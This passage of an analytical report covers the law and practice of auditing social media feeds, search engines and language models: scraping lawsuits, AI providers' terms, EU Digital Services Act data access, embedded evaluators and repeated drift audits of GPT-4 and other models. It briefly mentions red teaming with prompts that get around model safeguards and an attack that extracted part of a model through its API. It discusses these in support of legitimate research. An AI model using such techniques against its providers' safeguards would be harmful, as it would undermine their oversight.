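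Feed audits have less legal protection than audits of public search results because their simulated users log in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to collect data from password-protected pages after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. An auditor who opens new accounts after a ban and a warning letter is therefore in a weaker position than one who scrapes public search results.

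### Why contract risk remained

hiQ won on the CFAA but lost the case. In November 2022, Judge Edward Chen found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and by having contractors create fake accounts. The next month, hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop scraping and destroy the data it had collected. By then it had largely gone out of business. People often cite the appeals court's decision as proof that scraping is legal in the United States, but it did not prevent LinkedIn from enforcing its contract.

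Two rulings in 2024 about Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping tools and data, limited platforms' use of terms of service against scraping. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Chen decided that Meta's terms governed people's use of their accounts and did not cover collecting public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the case soon afterwards. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and Meta has since added that its ban on automated collection applies whether or not someone is logged in.

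Judge William Alsup went further in *X v. Bright Data*, reasoning that X would create a private copyright system that conflicts with federal law if it could use its terms to control who copied users' posts. Users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a licence to display them. Alsup later let X pursue a narrower argument that scraping had burdened its servers. Both judges sit in the Northern District of California, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow them.

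### X's suit against a research group

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, published reports criticising X for allowing hate speech and misinformation. In 2023, X sued CCDH for scraping posts in breach of X's terms of service. X also alleged that CCDH had used another organisation's login to access X's data in Brandwatch, a social media analytics tool (Communications Litigation Today, *Dismissal of X's Suit 'Huge Win' for Holding Social Media Accountable*, 2024). X claimed that CCDH had cost it "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue (Fortune, 2024).

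Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 without letting X amend its complaint. Breyer (2024) wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck the contract claim under California's law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which allows early dismissal of suits that target free speech. He dismissed the CFAA claim because X had not adequately alleged a loss that the law covers, according to the order's conclusion, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Court Strikes Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X* (2024).

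The contract claim failed largely because of the damages X asked for. X wanted compensation for advertisers' reaction to CCDH's reports, which would normally require a defamation claim and proof that the reports were false. CCDH had agreed to the terms in 2019, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* quotes Breyer's finding that X had not alleged CCDH knew, or should have known, at the time that scraping could cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

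Breyer did not decide that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping. Much of his reasoning would not apply to a platform that sued only for the cost of handling the automated requests. In November 2024, X introduced terms under which anyone who accesses more than a million posts in a day owes $15,000 for each million. With such a clause, X would not have to prove what the scraping had cost. Few audits collect posts on that scale, so the clause threatens large data collections more than tests with simulated users.

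X appealed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined other organisations in asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal. EFF (2024) argued that California courts should refuse to enforce anti-scraping terms against journalists and researchers when enforcement would chill speech on matters of public interest. On the CFAA claim, Nayar, a legal intern at EFF, warned that X's reading of the law would make it illegal to share a password with a relative. If the appeals court accepted the public-interest argument, researchers would gain much broader protection than Breyer gave them.

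The appeals judges heard the case around the end of September 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, they seemed sceptical. One questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No decision had been reported by early December.

### Google's copyright case against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi, the service Grossman and colleagues used to collect AI Overviews, on 19 December 2025. It brought two claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, one for bypassing a technical measure and one for providing a service that bypasses it. Google's terms also forbid automated scraping, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results* notes, but Google did not sue for breach of contract.

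The measure is SearchGuard, an anti-bot system that Google launched in January 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, when a search comes from an unrecognised source, SearchGuard sends the browser a JavaScript challenge that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the person noticing, while most automated systems fail and get no results. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its searches as human ones and, after solving one challenge, shared the resulting authorisation with browsers that had not solved one.

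Google objected that SerpApi sent hundreds of millions of automated searches a day, which Google had to pay to answer. Google also pays for some of the content in its results. Its deal with Reddit reportedly costs about $60 million a year and requires Google not to let others extract and sell the licensed content, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). SerpApi replied that it provides only what anyone can see in a browser, and accused Google of trying to limit competition.

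Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, and Google had said that only some of its results pages contained copyrighted material. She permanently dismissed the claims over pages that contained none. She also dismissed the claims over pages with licensed images in a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside the results, because Google had not shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. She gave Google another chance to show this.

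Google filed a second version in August, this time relying on permission from copyright owners. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it on 9 November, unpersuaded by Google's Reddit licence, its vague descriptions of two other licensing partners, or its privacy policy. Google had until 30 November to file a third version, or the case would end for good. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

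Google also won several arguments that matter to other scrapers. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that disguising browsers, changing IP addresses and solving captchas can amount to circumvention. She also decided that a company can sue even if it does not own the copyrighted work.

A court in New York reached a different result about the same anti-bot system, SearchGuard. Reddit had sued SerpApi and one of its customers, the AI search company Perplexity, for collecting Reddit posts from Google's results. The court let most of Reddit's circumvention claims proceed, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court found it plausible that Reddit had authorised Google to protect its users' posts with SearchGuard, and that some excerpts in Google's results were long and creative enough for copyright protection. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard cannot control access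 to pages that people can read freely, but the court compared it to a facial-recognition door that opens only for residents.

Both cases were at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The rulings differed partly because Reddit included details of its licence in its complaint that Google had left out of its first one. But Google cited the Reddit licence in its second complaint and still lost, so the courts also seem to disagree about how much permission a copyright owner has to give.

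### What the copyright theory means for search audits

Gonzalez Rogers' ruling best protects audits that record only links and their order. But Ulloa and colleagues advise researchers to save whole pages, which usually include excerpts and images, in case the layout changes. If other courts follow the New York decision, auditors who save whole pages could face a claim they would otherwise avoid. Saving AI Overviews could be riskier still, since they draw on other people's writing.

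Damages could be enormous because they grow with the number of searches. According to PPC Land, SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, calculated that even the $200 minimum, applied to Google's own count of searches, would come to $7.06 trillion. Academic audits could also incur large damages. Grossman and colleagues measured the noise in AI Overviews by running 100 queries twice in two cities and on two devices, for a total of 800 searches. If each search counted as an act of circumvention, the damages would be between $160,000 and $2 million. At the $200 minimum, damages for the 20.1 million pages that Wan and colleagues collected in 2020, before SearchGuard existed, would be about $4 billion.

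Nobody has brought such a claim against these researchers, and a court might well reject it. But buying results from SerpApi may not protect a researcher who faces one. The New York court found it plausible that Perplexity was itself circumventing SearchGuard, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. A researcher who chooses the queries, cities and devices does something similar, though for a different purpose.

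Official alternatives are scarce. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search API allows at most 10,000 queries a day, no longer accepts new customers and closes on 1 January 2027. Google offers its full-web search API only to partners with an agreement. Researchers who want to study Google's results without its approval therefore have to use volunteer panels or automated collection.

### Lawsuits and deterrence

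Most defendants in these cases were businesses that sold data or scraping services. hiQ is the clearest example of a scraper that was penalized, with a judgment against it and an order to destroy its data. CCDH is the main example of a research group sued by a platform. It initially won, but X's suit was still unresolved more than three years later.

That delay helps explain why a weak claim can be an effective threat. A small organisation has to find money and time for a defence before it knows whether it will win. Alex Abdo, of the Knight First Amendment Institute, said X's suit had imperilled research by "threatening it with ruinous liability". The institute supported CCDH in court, so it is not neutral, but his point has some support, as AlgorithmWatch gave up its project without being sued. Studies that researchers never start are harder to count than lawsuits.

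### Language model providers' terms

Like the researchers who bought ads, an auditor who pays for API access to a language model avoids most of the problems that scrapers face. A service that sends 20 short prompts an hour to check for changes looks like an ordinary customer. But the auditor has expressly agreed to the provider's terms, so they cannot use Bright Data's argument that the terms don't apply.

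The terms differ between the API and the chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms banned automatically extracting data or output, and Anthropic's banned access by bots or scripts except through an API key or with its permission. An auditor may therefore automate tests of the API but not of the chatbot, which most people use and which can behave differently. Scripting a browser to test ChatGPT puts an auditor in much the same contractual position as running simulated users on TikTok.

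Customers can generally benchmark language models, with conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from using their services to build competing models and from reverse engineering them. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses, has let customers publish benchmark results if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test and allow Google to benchmark their own public products. Those conditions would cause little difficulty for a university but might be a problem for a rival AI company.

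Providers have good reason to restrict extraction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used API responses, including token probabilities, to recover one layer of some of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The cheap hourly test for model changes also depends on token probabilities, so a provider that restricts them to protect its model makes that test harder, even if it doesn't object to auditing.

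Suspension is a more immediate risk than a lawsuit. All three providers reserve the right to suspend customers who break their rules. Auditors can test for drift with harmless prompts, but to test safety they may need to ask for instructions for a crime or try to get around the model's safeguards. The provider's monitoring software then receives the same prompts it would receive from a criminal. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced frames from films. A ban also interrupts the measurements in an audit that runs for years.

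### Safe harbours for AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers who test their systems, including by red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith, public-interest research that followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect the researchers from losing their accounts. The legal safe harbour resembles an earlier proposal by Abdo and others for research on social media platforms.

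The two commitments address different problems. A promise not to sue is of little use to an auditor whose account the company has just closed, and an auditor who keeps an account could still be sued after publishing. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not have sole discretion over who is acting in good faith, and they criticised Meta and Anthropic for policies that gave them this discretion. A company with such discretion could withdraw its protection from any researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

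Companies can reasonably worry that people with bad intentions will pose as researchers. The condition on disclosure helps by giving a company time to fix a dangerous flaw before the public learns about it. It suits drift monitoring less well, because a change in a model's refusal rate is not a security flaw, and an auditor who waits months to report it may be describing a version that no longer exists.

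Some researchers sought help from copyright law instead. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, but in October 2024 rejected one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The head of the US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from companies' control over their own services, not from Section 1201. She also thought that several common techniques, including prompts that get around a model's safeguards, probably weren't circumvention under that law. The refusal therefore did not make such research illegal, and an exemption would not have stopped a provider from closing an account.

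In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure policy. Meta refused to sign the code.

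This nearly combines the two safe harbours, but it protects evaluators who have gained access under the code, and each company publishes its own criteria for choosing them. An auditor who tests through an ordinary paid account cannot count on the same protection.

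## Can legal rights to data and invited access replace independent testing?

The European Union's code of practice for AI lets companies choose which outsiders get protected access. The stricter Digital Services Act (DSA) makes access a legal duty for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If auditors could get reliable data this way, many could do without simulated users and scraping, and would have less reason to fear bans and lawsuits. But so far, the DSA has led to audits and fines more readily than to data access.

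| DSA provision | Who gets access | What they can see | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | An auditing firm | Internal systems, to check compliance with the DSA | The company, which also pays |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers with no commercial interest | Data already public on the service | The platform, which processes applications |
| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Internal data | A national regulator |

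### The yearly audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to pay for their own yearly audits. Panigutti and colleagues explain that auditors' access to internal systems includes testing environments. Guidehouse, which checks Meta's housing ads, gets much less access.

Some auditors criticise the companies that pay them, though depending on the fee may make them hesitate. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor. The DSA lets a company decline its auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons, and leaves penalties to the European Commission.

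The audits assess whether a company met its legal duties, not whether its users were safe. They are also done only once a year, which is too infrequent to show that a ranking changed in a particular week.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023. According to the European Commission (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and collect only what they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Platforms handle applications very differently, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). According to Bruns's notes on another conference talk, X rejected about three quarters of its applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

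In December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for three breaches. Of that, €40 million was for the breach concerning researchers' access to public data. A committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision in January 2026. Marsh and Seiling (2026), who both work for projects that promote or track data access, examined it in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

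For five months after the duty began, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on the requests, all part-time. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It turned down researchers based outside the EU, and argued that studies of how people misused X were not about X's own systems. The Commission rejected both grounds. The data were public, and anyone could collect them by paying X $5,000 a month.

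The most useful part of the decision for auditors is the Commission's finding that a contractual ban on independently collecting public data is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Researchers who meet the conditions can scrape without asking first, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify. This greatly reduces the contract risk for scrapers in the EU, but those in the United States still face it. The finding might not have saved AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project, because volunteers' personal feeds may not count as public data.

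The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026, so judges could still reject the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data about the German federal election. X contested the order, and the election took place before the court had settled the dispute. In May the court lifted the order because the group had waited too long to claim urgency, but it accepted that researchers can bring such cases in Germany.

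### Internal data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) covers data that no scraper or panel could collect. Its implementing rules applied from 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data that a platform uses to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. Researchers can also request data that isn't on the list.

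A request goes through several steps:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal. They have to document their affiliation, funding and independence, explain why they need the data and show that they can keep them secure.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, decides whether the application qualifies. If it does, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
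3. The platform can ask for changes, for example because it does not have the data, and can propose mediation. Commercial interests are not an automatic ground for refusal, but they can lead to stricter security conditions.
4. The researchers receive the data or analyse them in a secure environment. The platform also supplies documentation, such as codebooks.

*If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is a research team's account of applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator replied that the application had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers had not proved that they met the conditions for vetted status or could keep the data confidential. Two of them had taken part in a pilot project on how such requests should work.

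Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official at the time, no researcher had yet obtained data. Four months later, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any requests.

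The delay comes partly from caution with sensitive data, and later applicants may find the process easier once regulators have published guidance. But an auditor who sees a feed change today cannot wait 80 working days for a first answer. Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, but Weller called them highly superficial.

Some questions still justify waiting for a platform to provide data. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests, asking how many people who search on Google still visit websites and how many stop after reading an AI Overview. Simulated users cannot answer that question, and a panel of real users could only provide an estimate.

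### The finding on TikTok's feed

The Commission can demand internal information for its own investigations. On 6 November 2026 it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the feed appeared to break the DSA. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

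The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to properly assess how its recommendations create or worsen these risks, and of not doing enough to reduce them (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026), and it can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

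The Commission therefore does not have to determine how much of what users saw came from the algorithm and how much from the supply of videos, a question several TikTok auditors could not answer. It can find a breach if TikTok did not investigate the risk diligently. This makes enforcement easier, but researchers would not learn from such a finding how strong the effect is or whether it has grown.

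### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, as the law firm behind Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes. By January 2027, OpenAI has to:

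- assess systemic risks every year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on them
- take reasonable measures to reduce those risks
- undergo a yearly independent audit
- give researchers access to data under both parts of Article 40
- publish a repository of the ads it shows in ChatGPT

The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to comply.

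It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that the strictest duties would miss risks such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

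The other available label, "platform", would have raised a different problem because platforms get legal protection for content their users post. The label could have implied that OpenAI merely hosts what its own model writes. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build.

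Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may cover more than its search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, they point out that OpenAI must assess risks from the service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also argue that the model's design and training affect the quality of its search answers. The Commission had not published the text of its decision in early September, so outside experts could not tell whether this broader reading was right.

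Model updates are harder still to fit into the DSA. The law firm Slaughter and May expects risk assessment to be more demanding for generative AI because the systems change so quickly, and notes that companies have little guidance. OpenAI has to do an extra assessment only before a launch that is likely to have a critical effect, and in practice OpenAI will be the first to judge which launches qualify. It might decide that a new model version needs an assessment but a new system prompt does not. None of the duties requires a public notice each time the model changes, so much version drift would go undisclosed.

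Article 40(12) could make a practical difference sooner. If the Commission applied its reasoning about X to ChatGPT, OpenAI could not use a ban on automated testing to stop qualified researchers from collecting public data. But ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, and it is unclear whether such an answer counts as publicly accessible.

### Facebook's missing users

A right to data is of limited use if the data are wrong. Facebook's data set for Social Science One, which described links shared on the platform, was incomplete. In September 2021 the company apologised to the researchers because the US figures covered only about half of its users there. *The New York Times* reported that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the error by comparing the data with a report on popular content that Facebook had published the month before.

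The error did more harm than randomly losing half the users would have. Facebook had left out people whose political leaning it could not determine from their activity, so the data described an unusually political half of the country. Suppose 10% of the links seen by that half came from unreliable sites, compared with 2% for everyone else. If both halves saw the same number of links, the true figure for the country would be 6%, but the data set would show 10%. Collecting more of the same data would not have corrected this.

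Giglietto needed a second source to notice the problem. In this case Facebook had published both, and had apparently not compared them.

### The 2020 election experiments

Accurate data can also mislead if the company changes its system during the study. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook (now Meta) ran a series of experiments with outside academics. One, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, involved about 23,000 consenting users. For three months, some of them got a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranked one. The newest-first feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources and had no measurable effect on political polarisation. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

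Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2024. They pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual when Guess and colleagues compared it with the newest-first feed.

Random assignment could not prevent this, because the emergency changes altered one of the two feeds being compared. The experiment still gives a fair estimate of the difference between the feeds during those months. To learn whether the result also held in ordinary times, researchers would have needed a dated record of the ranking changes, or measurements of the ranked feed before and after the changes. An outside panel could have provided the measurements, but it probably could not have provided the record.

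Meta also kept control of the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, praised the research as rigorous but described its independence as "by permission". The academics had the final say over the papers' content, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

### X's published code

In 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its feed, saying that outsiders could use it to work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. X released a major update in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an auditor could learn from that version, which has about 615,000 lines. They began with the code that assembles the For You timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They set aside code that the timeline no longer used and sorted the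 rest into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X uses | A penalty for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | A call to an outside service, and what comes back | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
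| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways to reach users |

They found 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something that X had not published. The most important were in the ranking itself. An unpublished model predicts how likely the viewer is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The code then multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

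score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

All 30 weights in the published code are zero by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers cannot tell from the formula alone which of two posts X would rank higher. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08. Documents published with the first release in 2023 gave replies 27 times the weight of likes. With those weights, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.86.

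Grok makes the system harder to inspect. The system can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, but X has published neither Grok's instructions nor its definition of spam. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for statistics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they could not rule out that unpublished systems use the label.

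Reading the code did provide information that outside tests could not. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. This fits the finding by Efstratiou and colleagues that the right's extra visibility on Twitter disappeared once they controlled for verification and other factors. The code suggests one possible cause of the extra visibility they measured in users' feeds.

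By 2025 X no longer used those multipliers, though the ranking model still received each author's verification status. Much of the old code remained in the release, including references to 36 missing settings. An auditor who did not check whether the timeline still used that code could easily have reported a mechanism that X had abandoned. Bekavac and Mayer want X to publish a new version whenever the running system changes, so that auditors can date their findings. Even then, outsiders could not confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

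### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators more access than most platform researchers have had. On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and compared it to having bank examiners work inside a bank. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop methods for examining how models work.

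| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Compared with OpenAI, Anthropic appears to have given broader access to fewer people. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements cover more organisations with different specialities, but a fixed scope could prevent an evaluator from investigating a problem that extends into another part of the company.

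Publication terms matter as much as access. A company has legitimate secrets, such as security details, but readers cannot judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing the removed text. A long delay before publication can also leave a report out of date. It would help if every report stated where the company redacted text and how long it delayed publication.

Both arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI could decide not to renew them, and the evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they evaluate. DSA auditors face similar pressure because the company they audit pays them, but the law requires an audit every year.

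### What outside tests add

An embedded evaluator can read internal records and question staff, and might learn about a change before any customer notices it. But customers may still receive a different model from the one the evaluator examined, and the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave outsiders no way to check. An ordinary customer who sends the same prompts every day can detect at least some substitutions without relying on what the company says.

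Outside data do not have to be extensive to expose a large error. In the invented Facebook example, the supplied data put the share of unreliable links at 10% when the true figure was 6%. Suppose an auditor looks at one randomly chosen link from each of 1,000 randomly chosen users and finds 6%. If 10% were correct, the standard error of such a sample would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

The gap of four percentage points is more than four times as large, so chance is a poor explanation. Real panels are not random samples, so the auditor would have to check whether the volunteers were unusual. But even an imperfect panel would have given researchers reason to question Facebook about its figures.

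Company records are better than independent tests for explaining a change and measuring how many people it affected. They can also cover periods when nobody outside the company was collecting data. A dated list of ranking changes and the results of TikTok's own A/B tests could have helped Ibrahim and colleagues work out why the feeds they recorded became more partisan.

Regular outside tests can make such records easier to obtain. The DSA requires vetted researchers to show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate, which is difficult if they do not know what they are looking for. A team that has seen a feed change in a particular week can ask for records of the company's changes and experiments from that week. If the company replies that nothing changed, the team can still take its own measurements to the regulator.

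## What have repeated audits of language models found?

Researchers have repeated the same tests on language models since 2023, at intervals ranging from a day to a year. Most found changes but could rarely establish the cause. The best-known early study showed how easily readers can mistake a change in a model's answers for a loss of ability.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By summer 2023, many GPT-4 users believed that the model had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study did not uncover a hidden change, but the comparison still mattered to customers who used an undated alias.

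One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. GPT-4's default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the test contained only primes.

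Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mostly from the long and expensive initial training, while a company can change behaviour cheaply and often through fine-tuning. They saw evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but none that the model had lost a capability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which gives a score of about 50% on a balanced test.

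The 84% for March could have come from a crude rule rather than real skill. The team drew its composite numbers evenly from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are divisible by 2 or 5. A program that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, which may be why they found no skill in either version. The score alone does not show whether GPT-4 followed such a rule.

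Results on writing code also depended on what the researchers counted. The table shows some of GPT-4's other results.

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passed the tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Survey questions answered with an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |

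The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, although the code itself had improved. Software that ran the model's output automatically would still have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes make it hard to build reliable products.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers to the opinion survey varied by chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but when the team ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June. Most of the change therefore came from differences between the versions. An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made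 new ones.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months with standard language tests. ChatGPT's reading comprehension score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell back to 25.10% in September. If the researchers had tested only in June and September, they would have missed that rise and fall.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

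Facchini carried out the most detailed repeat audit of bias, with 248,400 calls in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Facchini gave models from five providers a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how many euros. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the others were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

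Facchini reports the size of each bias as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / pooled standard deviation

In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation of the amounts was about €36,000, so the gap was 0.47 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. A year later, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

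The audit covered nine possible biases. The table shows five of them for gpt-4.1, which Facchini requested by the same dated model name each time. A positive number means the model gave the group more money than its comparison group.

| Group and comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
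| Female founder, compared with male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The October run repeated the September 2026 test five weeks later. The premium for elite education barely changed between the two runs, which makes it less likely that the fall over the previous year was noise.

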